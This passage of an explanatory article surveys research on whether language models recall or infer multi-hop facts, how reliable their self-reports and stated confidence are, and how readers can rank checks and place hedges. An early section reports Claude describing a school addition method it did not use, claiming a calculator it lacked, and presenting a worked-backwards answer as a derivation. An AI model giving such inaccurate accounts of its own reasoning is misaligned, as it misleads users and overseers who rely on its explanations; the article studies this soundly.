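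So the features indicate that a name is familiar, not that the model knows the requested fact or has recalled it. Einstein's name is equally familiar in "When was Einstein born?" and "Where was Einstein's mother born?", but the second answer may depend on an obscure bridge entity, his mother. If the features respond mainly to the name in the question, they would allow an answer to both questions. Lindsey and colleagues did not test multi-hop questions of this kind.

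### Explanations that don't match the method

The simplest way to find out how a model reached an answer would be to ask it. Lindsey and colleagues did this after Claude correctly added 36 and 59. Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

The trace instead showed two paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other used a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The researchers found the same paths when they traced the answer within the conversation where they asked for the explanation.

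Researchers suggest that Claude's ability to add and its ability to explain addition come from different parts of training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but it learned to add by whatever internal method made its predictions more accurate. Nothing in training requires the explanation to match the method. The same mismatch could easily arise with facts, because the training text contains many explanations of how people worked something out, and none of them describe what happens inside a network.

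The same study describes a more obvious mismatch, in which Claude wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423, though it had none. The trace showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one. When the user suggested an answer to a similar problem, Claude worked backwards from it to choose an intermediate value, but the written steps looked like a derivation.

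Written reasoning is therefore imperfect evidence that a model inferred its answer. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) tested how much models rely on an answer they can already see. Models were right 77% of the time when given a chain of reasoning that contained the answer, 58% when the answer was masked but the rest of the reasoning was intact, and 28% when given neither. The rest of the reasoning added 30 points and the visible answer added another 19, so the models used both.

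### Can models report on their own states?

Researchers have tested several kinds of self-report, and the one closest to telling recall from inference is about how much a model relies on its memory and on the prompt. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted a known fact, for instance by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome. They used the models' hidden states to measure how strongly each model favoured the remembered answer and how strongly it favoured the one in the prompt, then sorted each measure into three levels. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the models predicted these levels for new cases with some success.

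Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, checked whether this required any access to internal states. They trained simple classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the rest of the prompt:

| Model | What it had to predict | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Strength of remembered answer | 46% | 50% |
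| Llama 3 70B | Strength of prompt's answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Strength of remembered answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Strength of prompt's answer | 42% | 50% |

Classifiers given only the names did as well as the models, so the models' success is not evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may pick up on how common the names are, since models tend to rely more on memory for familiar entities. The comparison doesn't prove that the models relied on the names, and the classifiers could learn from several hundred examples, while the models had 30.

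The same objection applies to tests in which the source is visible. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a model either supplies the second word of a pair or reads it in the prompt, and then judges whether it supplied the word. It can often answer by checking whether the prompt contained a blank.

To rule out such clues, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal states of eight open models in some runs but not in others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. The models gave an altered run a higher score than an unaltered one 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

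Probes on the hidden states of two of the models still detected the alterations 75% and 96% of the time, so the information was present. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence in that answer tended to be lower when its hidden states had been altered. After fine-tuning to detect alterations, a model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, including kinds of alteration absent from its training. The models had up to 15 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better without special training.

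Some larger models detect alterations to their hidden states, but this may not mean they can identify the source. Singh and colleagues added a concept directly to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B, and the model often reported an injected thought. It also often did so when they left its hidden states alone and merely wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. It still performed near chance when given a separate option for interference through the prompt, so it may have detected only that something was unusual.

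Self-report seems to be a skill that a model has to learn separately from the task. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) finds that, during training, truthful reports lag far behind good decisions and then appear quite suddenly. It proposes judging a report by whether it uses the same internal computation as the decision it describes. A model could perhaps learn in this way to report whether it recalled or inferred an answer, but training it would first require correctly labeled examples, which are hard to get for real facts.

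### Tests an outsider can run

A user can't see a commercial model's hidden states, but can change the question and see how the answer changes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, did this with school mathematics problems that three small reasoning models had solved without writing any steps. They changed one number so that the old answer would be wrong, or they reworded the problem and left its meaning the same. The models had ten attempts at each problem, and one match was enough. The results in English were:

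| Model size | New number: old answer, no reasoning | New number: old answer, written reasoning | Reworded: right answer, no reasoning | Reworded: right answer, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

A model that still gives the old answer after the number changes may be reciting it. But the 27% to 32% figures are upper limits, because about 10% of the edits did not change the answer and a model could produce the old number by accident in any of its ten attempts. A model that doesn't give the old answer hasn't necessarily reasoned either, since it may have given a different wrong answer.

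Some of the failures after rewording would probably have occurred even if the researchers had asked the original questions again. They had chosen problems that each model solved at least once in ten attempts, and some of those successes may have been luck.

Changing a detail in a factual question works the same way, as when Emma Stone replaces Scarlett Johansson in the Olympics question. Testing several replacements is better than testing one, because the model may have memorised some of the new answers too.

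Rewording is less useful for facts. It can expose a model that has memorised a particular sentence, but a model can recall a well-known fact under almost any wording. Similarly, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) says that paraphrasing test questions deals with word-for-word memorisation, but that dealing with less literal memorisation requires new questions. Reversing a question can also help. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model may give a fact correctly in one direction but fail when asked for it in the other, which suggests that it stored a statement in a particular form.

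An outsider can also ask for each hop separately, in a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answer:

| Full question | Separate hops | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Both right | Recall or inference |
| Right | At least one wrong | Recall of the whole answer, a shortcut or luck |
| Wrong | Both right | The model failed to combine the facts |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | The model lacked a fact or couldn't recall it |

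This method is good at exposing failures and suspicious successes. It is least informative when everything is right, which is the most common case for a strong model on easy questions. Changing a detail is more informative in that case.

### Comparing answers with the training text

Researchers with access to a model's training text can look for signs of memorisation in individual words. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, did this for OLMo 2 13B, whose training text is public and searchable. For each token the model wrote, they took the 20 candidates it had rated most probable and counted how often each one followed the same preceding words in the training text. They then scored how closely the candidates' order by probability matched their order by frequency. If the match is close, the model may simply be continuing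 a familiar phrase. They calculated similar scores for associations with the question and with earlier parts of the answer.

In one example, the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list, and it wrongly wrote that the fruit was "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, and the score for the preceding words was 0.81 out of 1.

Across four tasks involving arithmetic, counting and capital letters, the score for the immediately preceding words was the highest of the three for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens. This doesn't mean that memorisation caused that many errors, because one of the three scores is nearly always the highest, and even a meaningless measure would put each of them first about a third of the time.

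A better test is whether the scores can locate mistakes. Within a faulty step, the highest-scoring token was wrong 29% of the time, compared with 13% for a random token. The top three included a wrong token 57% of the time, compared with 38% at random. The scores can therefore help narrow a search for mistakes, but a high score alone is not a sign of error. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect steps on familiar kinds of problem, and lower scores only on unusual problems.

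Li and colleagues did not test their method on chains of facts. It could in principle help there, much as the document search behind SOCRATES did, but it requires the training text, which users of Claude, GPT or Gemini don't have.

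## Whether stated confidence falls as chains lengthen

If a model stated lower confidence when an answer depends on more facts, readers would have some warning even if the model couldn't report whether it recalled or inferred the answer. Models' stated confidence seems to fall on harder multi-hop questions, but by less than their accuracy does. The evidence is mostly indirect, because few researchers report stated confidence for each number of hops.

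### What coherent confidence requires

Suppose an answer needs k facts, and a model gives them probabilities p₁ to pₖ of being right. However the facts are related, the probability that all of them are right must lie in this range:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all right) ≤ the smallest p

If a chain relies on four facts, each with a 0.95 probability of being right, the probability that all four are right is between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on how often their errors occur together. It is 0.95 if the errors always occur together. It is 0.80 if no two ever do, because the four 5% chances of error then add up to 20%. If the errors are independent, it is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, which is close to the bottom of the range.

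| Confidence in each of four facts | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

If a model is 95% sure of each of four facts, its confidence that all four are true must be between 80% and 95% to be consistent, so 99% would be too high and 70% too low. When the model is less sure of each fact, this range is so wide that it rules out very little.

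These limits apply only to the whole chain. A model can be more confident in its final answer than in its weakest fact without contradicting itself, because different chains can lead to the same answer. Suppose a model is 70% sure that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and 20% sure that Oliver Stone did, and 95% sure that each was born in 1946. Its confidence in the chain through Spielberg should be 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%. But its confidence that the director was born in 1946 should be at least 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.95, or about 86%.

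A model that is 95% sure of each of four facts and 81% sure of all four has coherent confidence, even if it gets such chains right only half the time. Calibration can be misleading too. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model that always states its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated on average. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two-hop and five-hop questions, and a model gets 90% of the two-hop questions and 50% of the five-hop questions right. It could achieve perfect average calibration by stating 70% every time, but it would be underconfident on every short chain and overconfident on every long one.

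### Confidence in a question and in its parts

Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on two-hop questions from MuSiQue. They compared its confidence in its answer to the whole question with its confidence when they gave it the correct answer to the first hop and asked only the second. In the *Jaws* example, the two questions would be "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" and "In what year was Steven Spielberg born?" The second should normally be easier, so the model should be at least as confident when answering it.

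When the model stated its confidence as a number, it broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions. But it nearly always gave extreme figures, mostly close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. The researchers also measured confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how many answers agreed. By this measure, the model was more confident in the whole question than in its second hop 31% of the time.

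Agreement also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. On a separate set of factual questions, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one 83% of the time with agreement and 56% of the time with stated confidence, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 31% probably overstates how often the model was incoherent. A model that wrongly identifies George Lucas as the director of *Jaws* may have high confidence in Lucas's year of birth but low confidence in Spielberg's. Its confidence in its answer to the whole question would then be higher than its confidence in Spielberg's year of birth because of a factual error, not an inconsistency. Two sets of 16 answers can also differ slightly by chance.

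The researchers also multiplied the model's confidence in the two hops and compared the product with its confidence in the whole question. The two differed by an average of 26 points when confidence was measured by agreement and 6 points when the model stated it, again because the stated figures were so extreme. Asking a small Llama model to think step by step reduced the difference from 24 points to 14. These averages ignore the direction of the difference, so they don't establish that models overrate combinations of facts. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) gives some evidence that they do. It reports that stated confidence is consistently higher than a second figure, which its researchers derived to reduce the tendency to rate combined claims as too likely.

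*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models follow the law of total probability, the rule used to add the Spielberg and Stone routes together. The seven frontier models it compares differ about 4.5-fold in how well they follow this rule. When a model persistently breaks the rule on a question, its estimate is more likely to be wrong. How well a model follows the rule is unrelated to how long it reasons.

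### Multiplying confidence in the parts

If models are too confident in whole answers, one remedy is to ask for their confidence in each part and multiply the figures. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) tested this on AI agents' attempts at long tasks, such as fixing software or completing office work. A second model read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent had succeeded. It either gave one confidence figure for the whole task or split success into separate claims, such as "the reported bug is fixed" and "the change caused no new bugs", and rated each one. The researchers then multiplied the ratings of the separate claims.

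The table gives the results with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and the actual success rate. Ranking is how often a successful attempt received higher confidence than a failed one.

| Tasks | Success rate | Calibration error: one figure | Calibration error: product | Ranking: one figure | Ranking: product |
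|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes | 73% | 18 | 9 | 66% | 57% |
| Office work | 39% | 49 | 13 | 60% | 62% |
| Tasks using written skill guides | 49% | 41 | 11 | 65% | 65% |

The product of the separate ratings was much better calibrated than the single overall rating, but no better at telling successes from failures. The single ratings were far too high, and multiplying numbers below 1 always gives a lower number, so much of the benefit may come from lower confidence alone. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, however, the product improved both calibration and the ranking of successes above failures on all three kinds of task, so rating the parts separately evidently added some information for that model.

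In a separate test on 495 attempts, the calibration error was 38 points when the model was told to break the task down internally and 35 when it was given the full list of claims but gave one figure. The error fell to 10 points only when the model rated each claim separately and the researchers multiplied the ratings. These claims are conditions for success, and many don't depend on one another, so the result may not carry over to chains of facts.

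A model's confidence in each step can also help locate a mistake. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the correct sub-questions for each MuSiQue question and measured its confidence in each step by how often repeated answers agreed. In 70% of the cases where the final answer was wrong, the step with the lowest confidence was the first to go wrong. There were only a few steps, so picking one at random would also have succeeded fairly often.

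### Does the gap grow with the number of hops?

Liu and colleagues also had the model answer each full question ten times with written reasoning, and used agreement among the final answers as its confidence. The table shows the results by number of hops. Answer quality measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference:

| Hops | Answer quality | Right answer ranked above wrong answer |
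|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 77% |
| 4 | 58% | 78% |

Answers got worse as chains got longer, but confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well. This doesn't show whether confidence was at the right level for each length, because a model can rank its answers well and still be 20 points too confident in all of them. The result also uses agreement as the measure of confidence, not stated confidence. Across all lengths, stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 69% of the time, compared with 77% for agreement.

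Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, provides a rough test of stated confidence. Three models answered questions from HotpotQA, which mostly need two facts, and from MuSiQue, which need two to four. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. If the confidence was at least 70%, the answer was final. Otherwise the model received more documents and tried again, up to three times. The accuracy of the final answers was:

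| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61% | 44% |

At the same 70% confidence threshold, accuracy was 17 to 26 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA. GPT-OSS retrieved documents 0.44 times per question on HotpotQA and 1.16 times on the harder MuSiQue questions, and Qwen3 showed a similar increase. Mistral's retrieval rate barely changed. It was only 0.26 times per question on MuSiQue, so on at least 74% of the questions, its stated confidence must have been 70% or more before it saw any documents, even though it could answer only 11% of them from memory alone.

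MuSiQue also differs from HotpotQA in ways other than chain length, and this comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of length. But the two studies together suggest that longer chains worsen calibration mainly because accuracy falls faster than confidence. Neither shows that stated confidence becomes worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This explanation would fit the data-room audit, in which about half of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 90 or more. To settle the question, researchers would need to report average stated confidence and accuracy at each chain length, on questions that are otherwise alike.

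### Stopping a search too early

A model that searches for documents also shows its confidence by when it stops. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, studied this with eleven models on chemistry questions of one to four hops. The models could search up to five times, and the first search was mandatory. The researchers left out questions that a model could answer from memory, and sorted the remaining attempts into three groups:

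| Group | Definition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Stopped after fewer searches than hops, without enough evidence | 61.5% |
| Underconfident | Kept searching after it had enough evidence | 73.2% |
| Well calibrated | Neither | 74.2% |

The evidence counted as insufficient if the search results covered less than 80% of the hops or supported less than 60% of the sentences in the model's interim answers.

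Several models, including DeepSeek R1, GLM 4.6 and Grok 4 Fast, became more overconfident as the number of hops rose from one to four. GPT-5 was the most overconfident, especially at three and four hops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the steadiest, with little overconfidence at any length. GPT-4o was underconfident and often searched too long on two- and three-hop questions.

Part of this trend follows from the definition. Every model had to search at least once, so none could count as overconfident on a one-hop question. On a two-hop question, a model could stop too early only after its first search, but on a four-hop question it could stop too early after its first, second or third. A model with the same tendency to stop early at every length would therefore appear more overconfident on longer chains.

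The definition can't explain why models differed on the same questions. GPT-5 often stopped after one search whatever the number of hops, while Sonnet 4.5 did so mainly on one- and two-hop questions. Among questions that each model had failed even with all the right documents supplied at once, GPT-5 was correct about 64% of the time when it stopped after one search, and Sonnet 4.5 about 79%. So models seem to differ in how well they detect that a longer chain needs more evidence.

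The 13-point difference in accuracy between overconfident and well-calibrated attempts doesn't measure how much early stopping lowers accuracy. Overconfident attempts are more common on long chains, which may be harder even for a model that searches enough.

### Correcting confidence after the fact

If a model's confidence is consistently too high, a developer can use past results to correct it. If answers with a stated confidence of 75% were right half the time, the developer can replace 75% with 50%. Chhikara fitted such a correction for each of the three models, using answers they gave before seeing any documents. He then applied the 70% threshold to the original and corrected confidence figures for the same stored answers, so any difference in results came from the correction alone.

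The correction raised the accuracy of final answers by 16 to 41 points by making the models more selective. It changed none of the answers and left their order of confidence essentially the same. On MuSiQue, Mistral's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 16% to 46%, but it gave a final answer to only 7% of the questions, and the share of all questions it got right fell from 16% to 3%. On HotpotQA, where the models were more often right, this share rose by 4 to 15 points for all three models.

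The correction also stopped working as the models saw more documents. Calibration errors before and after it, in percentage points, were:

| Documents seen | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 → 2.5 | 27.7 → 2.5 | 25.5 → 2.0 |
| One round | 27.4 → 18.1 | 12.2 → 9.5 | 22.0 → 5.5 |
| Two rounds | 27.3 → 16.7 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 21.0 → 7.0 |
| Three rounds | 15.4 → 23.0 | 6.1 → 8.0 | 12.8 → 14.6 |

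After three rounds, the corrected confidence figures were worse than the originals for all three models. The documents had made the answers much more accurate, so high confidence was more often justified, but the correction still lowered confidence as if the models were answering from memory.

Extra hops usually make a question harder, unlike extra rounds of documents, which make it easier. A correction fitted on short chains would therefore probably err in the opposite direction on long ones, leaving confidence too high. A developer could fit a separate correction for each chain length, but would first need to know how many hops a question requires.

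### Before and after solving

A model might not recognise that a question is hard until it has tried to answer it. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence twice, once before they attempted a question and once after they had answered it with written reasoning. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| Questions | GPT-5.4: before | GPT-5.4: after | Claude: before | Claude: after |
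|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 19.5 | 19.4 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Mathematics | 38.1 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 48.3 | 28.6 | 34.1 | 47.2 |

Answering first made almost no difference on trivia, where most questions test recall. It helped both models with mathematics and GPT-5.4 with logic, but it worsened Claude's calibration on logic. Kale limited every response to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer solutions and affected these results. Kale did not separate questions by number of hops.

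Two assessors then examined 200 wrong answers by hand. Confidence was highest when the model had made up a fact, at 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, and lowest when its reasoning was faulty. If this holds for chains of facts, low confidence would be a better warning of faulty reasoning than of a made-up fact.

Confidence was also less reliable on little-known facts, as with the confident errors about rare entities. On 201 Marathi questions about local news from the Indian state of Maharashtra, the calibration error before answering was 42 points for GPT-5.4 and 38 for Claude. Translating the ordinary trivia questions into Marathi had raised the error by only 1 point for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude, so language alone doesn't explain the larger error on local news.

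More reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looks at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Since every answer was wrong, the calibration error equals each model's average confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

### When written reasoning hides an error

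Signals that software can use to detect wrong answers include a model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gives to its words, patterns in its hidden states and disagreement between its repeated answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight detection methods still work when a model writes out its reasoning. They used four open models, three styles of step-by-step prompt, three sets of factual questions and a summarising task.

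In one case, a model was asked for Walter Matthau's first film. After written reasoning that appealed to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", it gave a wrong answer, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling occasionally produced the right film, *The Kentuckian*, so some disagreement among the answers was still visible.

Written reasoning made detection worse in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. About half would get worse by chance if it had no effect, so the average harm appears modest. Cheng and colleagues conclude that written reasoning most harms methods based on the model's judgment of itself and least harms those based on consistency. Their counts support this only in part. A method that asks the model to check its answer against other samples got worse in 68 of 96 comparisons, while the two consistency methods got worse in 48 and 56. But subtracting the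 other seven methods' counts from 440 leaves only 42 for stated certainty, so it got worse in fewer than half of its 96 comparisons.

Written reasoning also changes which errors remain to be detected. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 9.5% to 2.3%. If it mainly removed the easily spotted errors, the rest would be harder to detect on average, even if reasoning made no individual error harder to detect. But the models also tended to assign their wrong answers a higher probability with reasoning than without it. Readers can therefore expect fewer errors when a model writes out its steps, but can't count on it to sound less certain when it is wrong.

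## Deciding what to hedge and what to check first

A reader who can't check every claim in an answer may do better to start with a claim that others depend on than with the one most likely to be wrong, because a mistake in it can undermine every claim that depends on it.

### A five-claim answer

Suppose a town plans a plaque for a local engineer, Lucien Marchand, and asks a model about him. Marchand, the prize and all the probabilities are invented. The model's answer makes five claims:

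| Claim | Source | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | Recalled, famous | 99% |
| Marchand was born in 1861. | Recalled, obscure | 60% |
| He turned 28 in the year the tower opened. | Inferred from the two years | 58% |
| He could therefore enter that year's prize for engineers under 30. | Inferred from his age | 47% |
| The tower gets a new coat of paint about every seven years. | Recalled, unrelated | 90% |

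Marchand's age follows from the opening year and his birth year, and the claim about the prize depends on his age. The claim about the paint doesn't depend on any of these.

Suppose the model has a 98% chance of working out the age correctly if both years are right, and an 80% chance of getting the prize claim right if the age is right, because it may have the prize's rules wrong. The age is then right with probability 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.98, or 58%, and the prize claim with probability 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.98 × 0.80, or 47%. Errors in the two years may be related, but this would barely change the results, because the chance that both years are right is between 59% and 60% either way.

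In the table, a conclusion that is true only by luck counts as wrong, because the town would have no good reason to believe it. For example, Marchand would still have been under 30 in 1889 if he was born in 1863.

### Ranking the checks

The prize claim is the most likely to be wrong, but most of its risk comes from the birth year. If the prize claim is wrong, there is a 75% chance that the birth year is wrong too. The town also learns more from checking the birth year. If it is wrong, the town no longer has support for the age or the prize claim. If it is right, the age becomes 97% likely to be right and the prize claim 78%.

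A simple way to rank the checks is:

priority = chance of error × harm at stake ÷ cost of checking

The harm at stake includes the harm from every claim that depends on the result. Suppose an error in the prize claim would do 10 units of harm, because the plaque would credit Marchand with something he could not have done. An error in his birth year or age would do 2 units, and an error about the tower 1 unit. The inferences need checks of their own, so the ranking lists them separately:

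| What to check | Chance of error | Harm at stake | Minutes needed | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 40% | 2 + 2 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 0.56 |
| Inference from the years to his age | 2% | 2 + 10 = 12 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Inference from his age to the prize | 20% | 10 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Opening year | 1% | 1 + 2 + 10 = 13 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Paint | 10% | 1 | 2 | 0.05 |

The birth year comes first because it is doubtful and two other claims depend on it. The opening year supports the same two claims, but it is almost certainly right. The paint claim is ten times as likely to be wrong as the opening year, yet it comes last because nothing depends on it.

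The order of the checks can change with how long each one takes. If confirming the birth year took an hour in an archive, its priority would drop to 0.09, and the town might do the quicker checks first or leave the age and the prize off the plaque. If the organisers had published a list of eligible engineers, the town could quickly settle the prize claim from that list without the birth year.

Even if both years are right, the prize claim still has a 22% chance of being wrong, because evidence for each year, such as a birth certificate, doesn't establish what the prize's rules were. Someone also has to check whether a 28-year-old could enter.

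Stakes and effort already influence what people check. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI chatbots, and 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject makes them double-check. Most looked for information elsewhere or reviewed the chatbot's sources, and few asked the chatbot how confident it was. In separate interviews, one participant said they probably skip the sources when in a rush. The survey had no question about whether people consider which claims depend on others.

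### Choosing a remedy

A remedy helps only if it addresses the weak part of the chain:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model write out the bridge entity | Combining facts it knows | It may lack a fact or recall it wrongly |
| Ask about each hop separately | Finding the hop that fails | It may combine the separate answers wrongly |
| Put the facts in the prompt | Recall | The supplied facts may be wrong, or the model may misuse them |
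| Look up only the weakest fact | Recall, at a lower cost | The error may lie in another fact or in an inference |

Marchand's birth year is the weak part of this chain. If the model looked it up in a source that is right 95% of the time, the probability that the prize claim is right would rise from 47% to 74%. Making both inferences perfect but leaving the birth year at 60% would raise it only to 59%. Writing out the bridge would probably help more with a two-hop question about famous people that the model answers immediately.

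Asking about each hop separately is useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't always improve the answer. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of prompting two models from 2024 on arithmetic, logic and date problems. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning averaged 85%. Least-to-Most prompting, which splits a problem into sub-questions and solves them in order, averaged 80%. Chain-of-Verification, which drafts an answer and then checks it with further questions, averaged 78%. These problems supply most of the facts they need, so the ranking could differ when a model has to recall the facts.

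In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that a model should use its own uncertainty to decide when to search. That would avoid needless searches for facts like the tower's opening year. But a model that is confidently wrong about Marchand's birth year would not look it up, so his obscurity is a useful second reason to search.

### Deleting a claim and everything that depends on it

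A 2024 method by Mohri and Hashimoto scores each claim separately and removes the riskiest ones before a reader sees them. In Marchand's case, it could remove his birth year but keep his age, so the reader couldn't tell where the age came from.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, developed a method that takes these dependencies into account. It works as follows:

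1. One language model splits an answer into claims, and another lists which claims depend on which.
2. Each claim gets a risk score, based on how often it reappears when a model answers the same question five more times.
3. The software removes every claim above a risk threshold, then every claim that depends on a removed one.

A statistical technique called conformal prediction sets the threshold. People first mark the errors in a set of sample answers. The technique then uses these to choose a threshold at which a given share of filtered answers, such as 90%, should contain no faulty or unsupported claim. This guarantee holds on average for new questions that resemble the samples, so any single answer may still contain an error.

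The annotators labeled each claim by judging whether it would be true if everything it depended on were true. This tests an inference separately from its premises, and the town needs to test the prize claim the same way.

On competition mathematics, the method reached the 90% level and kept close to 80% of the claims. The filtered answers also helped a model on a second attempt. It got 28% of the problems wrong at first, but 10% wrong when the researchers gave it the filtered answers and asked it to fill in the gaps. When they filtered each claim separately instead, it got 26% wrong. This 16-point advantage was at the strictest of three settings, and at the other two it was only 5 or 6 points.

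An answer can pass the filter and still be useless. If the software removed every claim with more than a 30% chance of error, it would remove Marchand's birth year, then his age and the prize, leaving the town with only the tower's opening year and the claim about its paint. In mathematics, even at the 90% level, only 64% of the error-free answers still contained a correct final answer.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* that the 2025 method kept only 17% of the claims on average on one set of questions, and often kept none. Their own method checks the risk as the model adds claims and stops the answer when the risk crosses a threshold. They also propose a different goal of keeping all the true claims in a chosen share of answers while tolerating some doubtful ones, which may suit a reader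 who has time to check them.

These methods need a usable map of which claims depend on which. Rubin-Toles and colleagues could not get one for biographies. The maps made no sense and were sometimes circular, which the researchers attribute to the facts having no natural order. The language model also mapped long answers poorly. So their method remains unproven for an answer like Marchand's, which mixes separate facts with a few inferences.

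### Attaching the hedge to the uncertain link

A hedge keeps a doubtful claim but warns the reader about it. A blanket caveat such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information" applies equally to the tower's opening year and to the prize. A more useful answer would put the doubt where it belongs:

> I think Marchand was born in 1861, but I'm not sure. If that's right, he turned 28 in 1889. I'm inferring from his age that he could enter the prize, but I haven't confirmed its rules.

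This version separates doubt about a fact from doubt about an inference, and it shows the reader the two most important things to look up. The word "if" also makes the sentence about his age much safer, because his age has a 97% chance of being right if the birth year is right, but only a 58% chance as a flat claim.

The reader can check whether the stated reasons support the conclusion, even though the words "I am inferring" don't prove that the network combined facts to reach it.

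Yona and colleagues argue that a model that hedges everything equally "provides no signal" about which answers to doubt. They also want the wording to show why the model is unsure, distinguishing "It depends on what you meant" from "I do not recall". Blanket caveats may still make people more careful in general. *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of a tool for checking answers about research papers, notes that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective in experiments, and that marking uncertain words also reduces overreliance but often slows readers down.

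A hedge helps only if it appears on the right claims. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 people and a puzzle. In recorded games, a person had described a puzzle piece and an AI had tried to pick it out. Participants read the AI's message and decided whether to accept its move, in most conditions without seeing the board:

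| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Description of the chosen piece added | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges when the AI was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

The description alone helped a lot, because participants could compare the piece with the instruction. Writing out a bridge entity gives readers a similar chance to spot a mistake. Researchers who knew which moves were wrong placed the best hedges. When the AI's own uncertainty determined which moves were hedged, 13 of the 42 hedged moves were right, and participants accepted those 13 only 49% of the time, compared with 87% without the hedge. The task involved no recalled facts, so the percentages may not carry over to factual answers, but misplaced hedges could plausibly make readers reject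 true claims too.

The hedges that models produce unprompted may be a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *MRI-Eval* (2026) examined 5,460 free-text answers by four models to questions about MRI scanners. Hedging words identified the wrong answers no better than chance.

### Matching the wording to the confidence

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a way to choose hedging words that match a model's actual reliability. In the most successful version, the model answers a question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree is used as its confidence. The method corrects this figure using past results, then searches a list for hedging phrases that readers would take to express about the same confidence. A language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases.

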